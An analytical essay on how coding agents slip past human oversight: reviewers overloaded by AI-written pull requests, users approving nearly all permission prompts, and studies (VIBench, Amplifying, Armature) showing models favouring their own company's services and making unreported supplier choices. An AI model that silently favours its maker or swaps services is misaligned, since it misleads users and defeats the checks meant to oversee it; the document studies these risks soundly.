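In a company, the extra reading falls on colleagues. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. During that time, the company set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the company's pull requests. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review, and their median length had risen from 35 changed lines to 61.

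The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but approved twice as many pull requests without comment as before. Reviewers probably gave each change less attention than they used to, although an approval without comment does not prove that nobody read the code, since a good change may need no comment.

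The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes afterwards, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. This is reassuring about bugs but less so about replaced services, because teams usually reverse a change when something has broken, and they have no reason to reverse a switch to a new provider that works.

When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those written by AI were just as likely as the others to receive a human review and drew about 9% more comments. Research on other projects is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites one study in which many AI-generated pull requests received no review, and another, of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Reviewers seem willing to examine AI-written code closely,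 but there is now too much of it for them to examine it all.

### Permission requests that people stop reading

Permission requests let users stop unwanted actions, but when nearly every request is harmless, people learn to click "approve" without reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". The effect is older than coding agents. Wu and colleagues cite research showing that people pay less attention to warnings as they are repeated, and may not understand a permission request even when they see it.

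Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone does not show carelessness. However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they do object when the question is what to build or how to build it.

Anthropic also commissioned a direct test of attention. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. At some point in each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

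The decline fits approval fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest all along. Anthropic does not report whether the dangerous request appeared at a random point. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly. Even so, if only one tester in seven refused an obviously dangerous command, a request to install an unfamiliar email library would probably stop few people.

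According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either used a mode that skips permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can run almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips permission requests.

Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's paid plans have used the automated check by default, unless the user has chosen otherwise. The check is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. It would probably allow an edit that makes the program later send its email through Tidepost, because editing the file is none of these.

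Users who approve actions automatically do not necessarily stop paying attention. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users were more likely to let the agent proceed without approval, but also interrupted it more often when something looked unusual. Watching for unusual behaviour is a sensible way to catch an agent that has misunderstood the task, but it is less likely to catch a replaced service, because installing a library and editing a few files looks much the same whichever library the agent uses.

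### Nothing to compare the new code with

To notice a replacement, a developer has to know what was there before. The researcher in the Dragonfly case had chosen that framework and so noticed the switch to Google. Someone who never knew which service a program used has nothing to compare the new one with.

Coding agents make this situation more common. In the sessions that Anthropic analysed, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as what code to write and which files to change. Claude made the rest. These figures are approximate because they come from an AI model's reading of the transcripts, but they suggest that many users know what their program is for without knowing much about how it works. If an agent picked the shop's email provider a year ago and another agent replaces it today, the owner may not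 recognise either name.

Accepting unchecked code is a particular problem for people who cannot read it. Fawzy and colleagues surveyed 162 vibe coders in early 2026, with equal numbers of non-developers, novices and professional developers. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked AI-generated code before using it. The only respondents who said they never checked were non-developers.

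All three groups, including the non-developers, gave similar answers about the code's quality and its flaws. Less experienced users had more trouble understanding the code when something went wrong, and were more likely to ask the AI for another attempt than to look for the fault themselves. Fawzy and colleagues also cite a study in which people without formal training often failed to find errors in AI-generated code even after an explicit warning. Telling these users to be careful may therefore achieve little if they cannot check the code.

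The survey relied on self-reports, and "checking" could mean anything from reading every line to running the program once. The boundaries between the experience groups were also blurred. Of the 96 people whose answers the researchers could compare with a questionnaire from about four weeks earlier, 25 had changed how they described their level of experience. Only one of them moved between non-developer and professional, however, so the contrast between those two groups is fairly reliable.

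*Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of 101 sources outside academic publishing, found that vibe coders often skipped testing or left it to the AI. Asking an AI to look for mistakes could reveal that a service was replaced, but only if the model classifies the replacement as a mistake. A user who does not know that the program relies on an email provider is unlikely to ask whether the provider has changed.

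No published experiment appears to have tested how often people who cannot read code notice a substitution. Usage data does not measure this either. Anthropic found that people outside software occupations succeeded in 29% of the sessions that produced code, compared with 34% for those in software occupations. To count as a success, a session needed evidence such as passing tests, saved changes or a satisfied user. The bookshop owner's session would probably have qualified, since the tests passed and she was happy with the date.

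## Models that favour their own company's services

Google, Amazon, IBM and Alibaba make AI models that write code, and they sell storage, translation and database services that the code can use. Each company earns more when code written by its model uses its services.

Catal and colleagues built a benchmark, VIBench, to measure vertical integration bias. In one task, the code had to publish a batch of messages for other programs to read. Amazon's models used Amazon's messaging service, and all the others used Google's. Google's models showed no sign of bias on this task, because the unaffiliated models also chose Google's service.

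### The tasks and the models

VIBench has 20 scenarios, such as storing files, translating text and recognising speech, for which several companies offer comparable services. Each scenario has four small Python tasks, and each task has three prompts: a plain description, a partial program with gaps to fill, and a description followed by a list of suitable services. Thirteen models answered every prompt five times, which produced 15,600 programs.

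Ten of the models are affiliated with a company whose services appear in the benchmark, two each from Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Alibaba. The other three, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, served as controls because they have no known ties to any of those services. The study tested no Anthropic models.

Seven of the affiliated models and the three controls also worked as coding agents. Each completed 200 runs, for 2,000 runs in total across the ten models, and wrote ten core files per run. Four files did the same tasks as the single programs, two held helper code, and four did later jobs that could use any provider. In the messaging scenario, the later jobs were to summarise the messages, check them for unsafe content, translate them and store them.

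The prompts required the models to use an outside service but left the choice of provider open. VIBench cannot show how often models would make such choices in practice without telling the user, because the agent prompt did not allow explanations outside the files.

### How the bias score works

For each scenario, the researchers took the share of a model's programs that used its own company's services and subtracted the controls' share for the same company:

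$$\delta_{m,s} = p_{m,s} - c_{m,s}$$

Here *p* is the share for model *m* in scenario *s*, and *c* is the share for the controls. If a Google model uses Google in 60% of its file storage programs and the controls do so in 40%, the score for that scenario is +20 percentage points.

The overall bias is a weighted average of the scenario scores:

$$VIB_m = \sum_s w_{m,s}\,\delta_{m,s}$$

The weight *w* is the fraction of the model's programs that belong to the scenario. If the same Google model scored −10 points in translation and wrote the same number of programs for each scenario, its bias across the two would be +5 points.

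A program that uses two companies' services counts as half a program for each. A keyword search identified the companies whose services each program used from library names, web addresses and similar clues. Two of the researchers labelled 400 programs by hand, and the final version of the search matched their agreed labels for 397. This slightly overstates the search's accuracy, because the researchers had used the same 400 programs to improve it, but errors of this size could not explain the larger differences.

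### Results for single programs

The table shows how often each model used its own company's services, how often the controls used them, and the bias, which is the difference in percentage points. The controls' figures are averages of the published rates for the three models, so some of the differences are off by 0.1.

| Model | Own company, single programs | Controls | Bias | Own company, agents | Controls | Bias |
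|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 47.0% | 28.2% | +18.8 | 71.4% | 32.2% | +39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 23.8% | 28.2% | −4.5 | 48.5% | 32.2% | +16.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 27.7% | 27.2% | +0.5 | 26.8% | 19.9% | +6.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (OpenAI) | 35.1% | 27.2% | +7.9 | 38.1% | 19.9% | +18.2 |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 37.9% | 25.7% | +12.2 | 53.1% | 22.3% | +30.8 |
| Nova-2 Lite (Amazon) | 11.8% | 25.7% | −13.8 | – | – | – |
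| Granite 4.0 H Small (IBM) | 3.2% | 0.2% | +2.9 | 4.0% | 1.6% | +2.4 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny (IBM) | 2.8% | 0.2% | +2.6 | – | – | – |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus (Alibaba) | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.0 | 4.4% | 1.2% | +3.3 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash (Alibaba) | 3.3% | 0.3% | +3.1 | – | – | – |

In single programs, six of the ten affiliated models had a statistically significant bias towards their own company's services, including at least one model from each company. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest bias, at 18.8 points. The IBM and Alibaba models rarely used their own company's services, but the controls almost never used those services.

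Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Amazon's Nova-2 Lite, leaned significantly away from their own companies' services. Nova-2 Lite used Google's services in 44.7% of its programs and Amazon's in 11.8%.

Nova-2 Lite's results also make the bias figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash less certain. Nova-2 Lite and IBM's Granite 4.0 H Small (41.7%) used Google almost as often as Gemini did, although neither model's developer has an obvious reason to favour Google. The three controls' rates ranged from 18.9% to 33.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias would have been about 2 points if measured against Nova-2 Lite alone, and 28 points against xAI's model alone. The study's confidence intervals do not cover this uncertainty, because the researchers resampled the prompts but kept the same three controls.

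The OpenAI results are harder to interpret because OpenAI does not offer most of the services tested. Catal and colleagues classed it with Microsoft, its partner, so in at least 17 of the 20 scenarios the service that counts as OpenAI's "own" is Microsoft's. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a new agreement under which Microsoft remains its primary cloud partner. But according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026), the agreement also lets OpenAI offer all its products through any cloud company, and OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google. OpenAI therefore probably gains less from a program that uses Microsoft's cloud than Google does from one that uses Google's. The published scores also do not separate Microsoft's services from OpenAI's own models, so GPT-5.4 Mini may only have favoured OpenAI's models.

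### Larger differences in agents

All seven affiliated models had a significant positive bias when they worked as agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash again had the largest, at 39.2 points. This result depends much less on the choice of controls, because Gemini used Google in 71.4% of the core files and no other company's model did so in more than 41.8%. Nova Pro similarly used Amazon much more than other companies' models did.

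Gemini 2.5 Pro went from −4.5 points in single programs to +16.3 points as an agent working on a larger project. It used Google's services about twice as often in the agent runs, so a test of single programs alone would have suggested the opposite of how it behaved as an agent.

GPT-5.4's bias rose from 0.5 points in single programs to 6.9 points in agent work, but only because the controls' use of Microsoft and OpenAI services fell from 27.2% to 19.9%. GPT-5.4 itself used those services slightly less often as an agent. The same drop in the controls explains most of GPT-5.4 Mini's increase. The claim that agent work increases the bias is therefore well supported for Google's two models and Nova Pro, but less so for OpenAI's.

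The researchers repeated the agent runs with a different program controlling the agents. The Google, OpenAI and Amazon models still had a positive bias, from 8.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 37.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The bias nearly disappeared for IBM's model (+0.2) and Alibaba's (−0.9), so the small effects in the table may not be reliable.

It is unclear why agents would be more biased. Agents can use tools and work in steps, but in this study they also had to produce ten files per request, while the single-program prompts required only one. A model that has to store, translate and summarise messages may choose one supplier that can do all three, and its own company is an obvious candidate. Separating these explanations would require asking a model for all ten files in a single reply, without tools.

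### Listing the alternatives in the prompt

In VIBench, giving models a list of suitable services reduced the bias for some and increased it for others, even though a list should make it easier to consider other companies. The comparisons below are with the plain description of the same tasks.

In single programs, the list lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias from 30.9 points to −3.5, which is not significantly different from zero, but raised Nova Pro's from 4.9 points to 16.8. In agent runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias stayed at about 39 points with or without the list, while Nova Pro's fell from 51.0 to 10.6. The list also lowered GPT-5.4 Mini's bias in agent runs, from 22.8 points to 13.5, but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 13.1 to 19.6.

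A list may prompt IBM's and Alibaba's models to use services they would otherwise leave out. Qwen3 Coder Flash showed no bias with the plain description but favoured Alibaba by 9.2 points with the list. Both of IBM's models showed a similar change. The controls received the same lists, so the general effect of mentioning a lesser-known company does not fully explain the change.

The order of the list mattered too. The researchers normally shuffled it, but in a separate test they controlled where the model's own company appeared. Agents chose their own company in 67.3% of core files when it came first and in 30.2% when it came last. That 37-point gap is almost as large as the biggest bias in the main results. In single programs, the effect differed between models. Nova Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini chose their own company more often when it came last. *BiasBusters* (2025), a study of how models choose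 between interchangeable online services, also found that list position can affect the choice.

When the researchers left the model's own company off the list, agents chose it only 0.7% of the time, although the prompt allowed them to use unlisted services. The bias therefore rarely led agents to go beyond the options they were given. Whoever writes the list, which could be the maker of the coding tool, has a lot of influence over which service is used.

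### Does the first choice carry over to later files?

A biased choice in one file would matter more if it led the agent to use the same company elsewhere. To check for this, Catal and colleagues first counted how many runs used the model's own company in the first core file. Then, in those runs only, they measured how much of the later work also went to that company. For example, if a Google model used Google in three of the four later files and both Google and Amazon in the fourth, the run would score 3.5 out of 4, or 87.5%.

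Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file in 149 of 197 runs (75.6%). In those runs, Google's share of the later files was 90.3%. GPT-5.4 Mini chose Microsoft or OpenAI first in 40.9% of runs, and their share of the later files was then 79.3%. The later files did not have to use the same provider, and Catal and colleagues suggest that an early choice can "cascade" through a project.

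The figures do not show that the first choice caused the later ones. A model that used Google for 90% of later jobs, whatever it did first, would also score about 90% on this measure. The score needs to be compared with Google's share of the later files in the 48 runs that began with another company. If that share was 88%, the first file made almost no difference, and if it was 30%, the two choices were closely linked. The paper does not report it, and the significance test is no substitute because it appears to check only whether the carry-over is greater than zero.

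The hints from the other models are mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro used Google first in 52.3% of runs, and Google's share of the later files in those runs was 51.2%, as one would expect if the first file had no influence. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, the first file seems to have had an influence. Qwen chose Alibaba first in only 4.5% of runs, but Alibaba's share of the later files in those runs was 77.8%. If Qwen had a constant 4.5% chance of using Alibaba in any file, it would almost never have reached such a share.

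But 4.5% is only nine runs, and the confidence interval for the 77.8% is 44.4% to 100%. The published scores imply that all nine runs had a list of services in the prompt, which may have encouraged Qwen to choose Alibaba in both the first file and the later ones. Many of the later jobs also involve AI, such as summarising text, and Qwen might well call another Qwen model for these even in a project that mostly uses Amazon. The 189 runs in which Qwen started with another provider would help to settle this.

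Even a clear difference between the two groups of runs would not prove that the first file was the cause. The prompt described all ten files from the start, so an agent could have chosen one company before it wrote anything. Correcting the first file early should change the rest of the project if that file influences the others. If the agent instead has a general preference for the company, the user would have to correct each file.

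A direct test would change the first file and see what the agent writes next. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, did this for coding conventions, such as whether a program returns an ID as a number or as text. They gave four agents a small web application for managing projects and tasks, and asked them to add a function for tasks. Without examples to follow, the agents made the same default choice in 359 of 360 runs. When all the existing code used the opposite convention, the agents followed it, also in 359 of 360 runs.

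Existing code can strongly affect what an agent writes, but the effect depended on where the code was. When the three existing files for tasks used one convention and the three for projects used another, agents nearly always copied the task files, and followed the project files in only 13 of 360 runs. A provider choice might still spread to unrelated jobs in VIBench, because the later files had no existing code of their own to copy, so the first file would have had less competing code. Zhu and colleagues also told the agents in the 360 runs to follow existing conventions, and nobody appears to have run the same experiment with providers.

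### Possible causes of the bias

Catal and colleagues say that they measured what the models chose, not why, and that their results are not evidence of intent. They also accept that the services differ. Some are more popular or better documented than others, and comparison with the controls only partly accounts for this. A Google model may also have learned Google's libraries best from its training data. The study does not report whether the programs worked.

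Another possibility is that models favour their companies in general. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) asked 21 models to discuss negative news stories about AI companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable to their own company than the other models' answers would predict. It found no such evidence for models from Google, Alibaba or Meta. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst, and mentioned that the user was thinking of investing in a particular company. Claude models gave a lower probability when that company was Anthropic, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

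Google's models therefore had the strongest bias in code but no sign of favouritism in conversation. The studies used different versions of Gemini, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that the training data is a more likely explanation for the bias in code than a general bias towards Google. xAI and DeepSeek, whose models were the most partial in the news study, supplied two of the controls in VIBench, but this is not a problem because neither company's services were in the benchmark.

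Finke and Casper point out that a company could cause favouritism deliberately, or by accident, for example by training a model on text written by its employees. A model might also favour its maker merely because it can identify which company made it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) gives some support to this last explanation. In word-association tests, models given a false identity favoured the company they were told they belonged to over their real maker. The same method would work for code. If Gemini began to choose Amazon's services after the prompt described it as an Amazon model, the identity given in the prompt would be a likely cause. If it still chose Google's, its training would be the better explanation.

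### Why the result looks like good design

Suppose the bookshop owner asks an agent to store product photos, translate customer reviews and filter out abusive ones. The agent uses one company's services for all three. A programmer who reviews the code sees libraries that work in similar ways, one account and one bill. These are real advantages, and many programmers would have made the same choice.

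If the agent had picked three different companies, the reviewer would probably have asked why. With one company, each new service seems to follow naturally from the last, and only the first choice needed a reason. The code does not show whether the agent compared alternatives. The reviewer also cannot detect bias from a single program, because an unbiased model could have written the same one.

The arrangement also becomes harder to undo as the project grows. Replacing three services from one company would mean rewriting three parts of the program and moving the stored photos, and the owner might decide the work was not worth it even if prices rose. VIBench did not test how reviewers react to such code. A reviewer with doubts could use the benchmark's method on a small scale by giving the same request to a model from an unrelated company and checking whether it picks the same services.

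## What coding agents install when the user names no tool

People often ask a coding agent for a feature, such as payments, without naming a company or library to supply it, so the agent picks one or writes the feature itself. Two firms, Amplifying and Armature, have measured these choices on a large scale. Both earn money from companies that want agents to choose their products, so it matters how they collected their figures.

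### What Claude Code chose

Amplifying's first study, *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, February 2026), used 100 prompts that named no tool, in 20 categories such as databases, email and payments. Some prompts were questions ("i need a database, what should i use") and others were instructions ("add user authentication"). Claude Code worked in four small starter projects: a project management website, a Python data service, an invoicing app and a command-line tool. Not every prompt suited every project, which left 270 combinations of prompt and project. Three Claude models responded to each combination three times, producing 2,430 responses.

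Another copy of Claude Code then read each response and recorded the main tool recommended. It identified a main tool in 2,073 responses (85.3%). In another 136 (under 6% of the total), the agent asked about the user's needs instead of choosing.

In some categories, the agent nearly always made the same choice. It picked GitHub Actions, which tests and releases new versions of a program on GitHub's computers, in 152 of 162 responses with an identifiable choice (93.8%). For payments, it picked Stripe in 64 of 70 (91.4%). The other six contained mock payment screens, so it never made another payment company its first choice. Ong and Vikati say they cannot tell whether the agent picks a tool because it is better or because it appears more often in the training data.

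The agent disclosed most of these choices. Ong and Vikati identified them from the text of its replies, so the user could usually read the tool's name, though developers often skip the agent's explanation and can miss it. The replies also recommended an average of 0.7 to 1.0 alternatives, depending on the model. Relying on replies limits what the study can show about finished programs. Ong and Vikati say they recorded what the agent installed, but a tool named in a reply does not always end up in the manifest, and some replies only answered a question.

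### Code written in place of a product

Claude Code wrote its own code instead of using an existing tool in 252 responses, or 12% of those with an identifiable choice. It did this most often for feature flags, which turn parts of a program on or off for some users. Custom code made up 69% of the identifiable choices for feature flags (55 of 80). Another 55 feature-flag responses had no identifiable choice, partly because the agent asked questions first, so custom code made up 41% of all feature-flag responses.

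For the Python service, the agent wrote the login system itself in 100% of responses where its choice was identifiable. These systems count as "custom" even though they used outside libraries to scramble passwords and to sign the tokens that prove a user has logged in.

A product and custom code leave the owner with different obligations. If she uses Stripe, she has a contract, pays fees on her sales and sends customers' payment details to another company, but Stripe's staff maintain the payment system. A custom login system involves no supplier fees or data sharing, but she is responsible for finding and fixing security flaws, such as one that lets a customer into another's account. An owner who cannot read code may not know that she has this responsibility.

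Newer models more often write their own code instead of installing a tool. In *What Fable Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) repeated the study in July with Claude Fable 5. Custom code made up 21.4% of Fable 5's identifiable choices, up from 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model in the series. Fable 5 wrote its own cache, a temporary store that saves a program from repeating work, in 16 of 28 cases, while Sonnet 4.5 never did. Ong and Vikati attribute the rise to greater ability, but the two models that wrote the most custom code also had more recent training data, so the cause is uncertain. Fable 5 still chose Stripe and GitHub Actions every time it made an identifiable choice in their categories.

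In one reply, Fable 5 explained that it had not used Supabase, which provides databases and logins, because Supabase needs an account and keys that only the user can create. It had instead written a login system that ran in the browser, and it said that Supabase could replace this later. A login check that runs only in the browser is fine for a demonstration but cannot protect real customers' data, because visitors control their own browsers. In about a third of its custom builds (53 of 163), Fable 5 named a product that could replace its code later, which is useful if the owner reads this before customers start to sign up.

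### Different agents, different suppliers

The same request can lead to a different supplier if the user switches agents. Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) compared 1,452 choices by the two agents in 12 mostly new categories. The agents' most common choice was the same in seven categories, and in six of those it was custom code. One of the six was code that controls what each user may see or change. Claude Code wrote this itself in 81% of cases and Codex in 55%. For text messages and push notifications, Claude Code chose Twilio in 59% of cases and Codex in 25%. Some of the widest gaps involved products that OpenAI or Anthropic had bought, although Amplifying calls this link correlational.

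The language of the request also affects which tool an agent chooses. In *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, Ong and Vikati (2026) put 60 questions to three agents in English and in Chinese, always from US internet addresses. One agent was Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5, and the other two ran Chinese models. The table shows how often an agent's first choice changed when the researchers translated the question and when they repeated it unchanged.

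| Model | Changed after translation | Changed on repeating the question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 47.2% | 29.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 60.9% | 34.9% |

Translation therefore changed the recommendations by more than the usual variation, though only modestly for Claude. For maps, GLM-5.2's most common choice changed from Mapbox, an American company, to Amap, which Alibaba owns. But for payments, Stripe was a main recommendation in all 30 English answers and 29 of the 30 Chinese ones.

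The models seem to answer as if someone who writes in Chinese has customers in China, where some Western services are hard to reach or pay for. This assumption is sensible, but it would be wrong for a Chinese-speaking shop owner in Toronto, whose customers' data could then go to a supplier in a country where she does no business. Many of the Chinese answers, 28% of Claude's and nearly 60% of the other two models', made the assumption visible by giving separate advice for users inside and outside China.

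*What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026), a post on Pinggy's company blog, reports on a larger study by Armature, which ran 16,893 sessions with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor and published results from 5,292 of them. The prompts imitated four kinds of user, from vibe coders who describe a symptom to engineers at large companies who mention compliance and purchasing rules. One Gemini model simulated the user, and another identified the provider the agent had used.

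All three agents chose the same provider in 42% of cases. But for a feature that talks to users, Claude Code tended to use Twilio, Codex used OpenAI's own service and Cursor used Vapi. Enterprise DNA's *Coding agents disagree on vendors 58% of the time* counts all the other cases as disagreement, including those in which two agents agreed and only the third differed.

Some of the disagreement is probably chance. In Amplifying's first study, a single model given the same prompt three times chose the same tool in all three runs only 73% of the time. Three agents with identical preferences might therefore fail to agree in about a quarter of cases. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts, but it suggests that real differences between the agents explain only part of the 58%.

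Some agents come with their own platform. According to Amplifying, OpenAI's Dots by default builds apps on OpenAI's platform, which uses Cloudflare's technology, instead of using separate outside services. In a comparison with Meta's Muse, Dots published its app through ChatGPT Sites, while Muse ran its apps on local servers and tried to open them to the public. Dots's approach spares users from having to find a host, which is convenient for someone who has never published a website, but it also means that users in effect choose a host when they choose the agent.

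### What readers can check

Amplifying sells benchmarks and tests to developer-tool companies to help agents "find, understand, and use" their products. Armature, as Pinggy quotes it, "sells growth services to dev tools" and studies how to influence agents' choices. Both firms gain customers if toolmakers believe that agents decide which products succeed, so they have a reason to exaggerate how much agents' choices matter, but no obvious reason to invent a lead for Stripe.

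Amplifying's first study is the easier one to check. Ong and Vikati describe the prompts, model versions and sample sizes, and say that the raw responses and analysis code are on GitHub, so readers could recount the choices. The main weakness is that Claude Code identified its own choices. The researchers checked 50 of these identifications by hand and found about 85% correct. The published margins of error don't account for these errors, which could reverse a close result but could hardly produce the 64 to 0 result among payment companies. In the comparison of English and Chinese, the researchers identified the choices by hand, but each model gave only 10 to 30 answers per category in each language.

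Armature's 42% warrants more caution because the published results include less than a third of the sessions, and Pinggy does not explain how Armature selected those sessions. Pinggy also gives the number of projects as 75 in one place and 51 in another. The two firms' results agree on payments. Armature's agents chose Stripe in nine out of ten cases and never chose PayPal, although they mentioned it in 139 sessions.

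### What "add payments" decides

Ong and Vikati print a shortened reply to the prompt "add payment processing to this app". Claude Opus 4.5 was working on the project management website. It said that it would use Stripe because Stripe is the standard for this kind of business and works well with the website's framework. Neither reason concerns price. The rest of the reply contains several more decisions:

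| Decision | What the agent chose | What the owner might have considered |
|---|---|---|
| Which company takes the payments | Stripe | Fees, countries served, a contract with another company |
| What customers can buy | Subscriptions, with code to track changes to them | Single purchases only |
| Where customers pay | Stripe's components inside the website's own pages | A separate page run by the payment company |
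| How the website learns of a payment | Stripe sends a message to a new address on the website | What happens if a message is lost or forged |
| Where billing records are kept | In the website's database as well as at Stripe | Privacy, and which record to trust if they differ |
| Which software to add | Two Stripe libraries | Who will keep them up to date |

The owner can easily learn about the first decision because the reply begins with Stripe's name. The code also needs a secret key from a Stripe account, so if she has no account, she has to open one before the website can take money, and she can read the fees and terms then. Most of the other decisions also appear in the reply, but in phrases such as "webhook handler" that only a programmer would recognise as choices.

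She gets no such warning when the agent writes the login system itself, because she doesn't have to sign up for anything, no invoice arrives, and the login page works. She also gets no warning about a paid service if its key is already in the server's settings, as the trial key for Tidepost was in the bookshop example.

### Whether a default needs the user's consent

A default is not a substitution, and it may suit the user well. A programmer hired to add payments might well choose Stripe without much discussion, and the owner would probably be content. Popular tools tend to have good documentation, and people who can fix them are easier to find. If the agent asked about all six decisions in the table, many users would click through the questions, as they already do with permission requests.

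The agent has only the information in the prompt, the project and whatever it looks up. The user may have negotiated a lower rate with a payment company other than the one the agent picks, promised customers that their data would stay in Europe, or work for an employer that must approve every new supplier. A user who doesn't realise that the agent is about to choose a service has no reason to mention any of this. Reviewers may not raise these issues either. Enterprise DNA points out that the code can look fine in a pull request while nobody reviews the business decision inside it.

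Armature's results suggest that telling users what an agent has picked would make a difference. According to Pinggy, Amazon's S3 was the most common choice for file storage, but Cloudflare's R2 gained ground when the simulated user objected to the cost. A real user could object only if she knew the agent had picked a paid service. Agents also apply their own priorities. They often passed over the email provider Mailgun after reading that its free plan had "1-day retention", a limit that might not matter to a small shop.

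Whether a default is acceptable should therefore depend on what it commits the user to. The agent need not ask her which library should format dates, since a programmer can easily replace it later. Before the agent adds a service that will charge her or hold her customers' data, it should tell her which company provides it, the likely cost and where the data will go. If it writes its own login system, it should say that someone will have to maintain it. Each disclosure takes a sentence or two in plain language, and the agent would need to wait for an answer only when the choice would be hard to undo.

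## Changes that pass the same tests

An agent also makes choices that involve no outside company, such as how to search a list, what the program does when something fails, and how much of the existing code to rewrite. Two very different programs can pass the same tests, so the tests many users rely on may not catch a bad choice.

### What a passing test leaves open

Suppose the bookshop owner asks for a check that nobody is on her mailing list twice. The agent might compare every address with every other one:

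```
def has_duplicates(items):
    for i in range(len(items)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(items)):
            if items[i] == items[j]:
                return True
    return False
```

Or it might use a *set*, which can tell almost immediately whether it already contains an item:

```
def has_duplicates(items):
    seen = set()
    for item in items:
        if item in seen:
            return True
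        seen.add(item)
    return False
```

One test supplies three addresses, two of them identical, and expects "True". Another supplies three different addresses and expects "False". Both versions pass both tests in a tiny fraction of a second.

A list of *n* addresses contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Three addresses make three pairs, but 100,000 addresses make about 5 billion. If the list has no duplicates, the first version has to compare every pair, while the second needs only 100,000 lookups. On a computer that does 20 million comparisons or lookups per second, the first version takes more than four minutes and the second takes 0.005 seconds. However, the set needs memory for every address it stores, and in Python it stops with an error if the items are of certain types, such as lists.

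Speed is one of several things that ordinary tests often leave unchecked, and each needs a test of its own.

| What can change | Example in the bookshop | A test that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The program compares every pair of addresses | Run the check on 100,000 addresses with a time limit |
| Memory | The program loads every past order to count today's sales | Run the count on a full-sized database with a memory limit |
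| Behaviour after a failure | The program tries to send an email once instead of five times | Make the first attempt fail and look for a second |
| Where data goes | Tidepost delivers the email instead of Heronmail | Check which company's server the program contacts |
| Answers to untested inputs | The program starts to treat "Ana@" and "ana@" as two people | Include addresses with capital letters |

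### Words in the prompt that change the method

A model's choice of method can depend on parts of the prompt that do not describe the task. Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026) tested this with 46,535 short programs in *The Invisible Lottery*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML. They used 11 tasks, such as searching a text for a word. They kept the task descriptions the same and added 19 types of *cue*, meaning extra text that does not name a method. Some cues stated a priority, such as saving memory. Others gave the model a role, such as a junior developer, or were meaningless, such as a team name, a colour or a random code.

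The study covered 15 model configurations, some of them variants of the same model. GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7 answered each prompt five times. The other ten, which included versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen, mostly answered once. A labelling program identified the algorithm in each answer from the code's structure. Its labels matched those from a check of 100 samples 87% of the time.

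For each task and type of cue, Narula and colleagues calculated the largest difference that a change of cue made:

$$\max_{a,\,c,\,c'} \left| P(a \mid c) - P(a \mid c') \right|$$

Here *P*(*a* | *c*) is the share of a model's programs that used algorithm *a* when the prompt contained cue *c*. If a model used an algorithm in all five programs with one cue and in none with another, the difference is 100 percentage points. Some differences were that large, and the average for the five main models was 50 points.

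The table shows some of the largest shifts, with the share of programs that passed the tests under each cue. Each figure comes from at most 35 programs, pooled across the models.

| Task | Method | Use with one cue | Use with another | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit every item in a tree | Recursion | 89% (readability) | 0% (memory) | 100% and 100% |
| Calculate running totals | Sliding window | 86% (no cue) | 42% (readability) | 91% and 91% |
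| Work out a sum typed as text | eval | 70% (prototype) | 6% (job interview) | 97% and 63% |
| Calculate a Fibonacci number | Loop that stores two numbers | 100% (junior developer) | 14% (academic) | 100% and 80% |
| Limit how often users send requests | Sliding window | 90% (no cue) | 4% (memory) | 68% and 11% |

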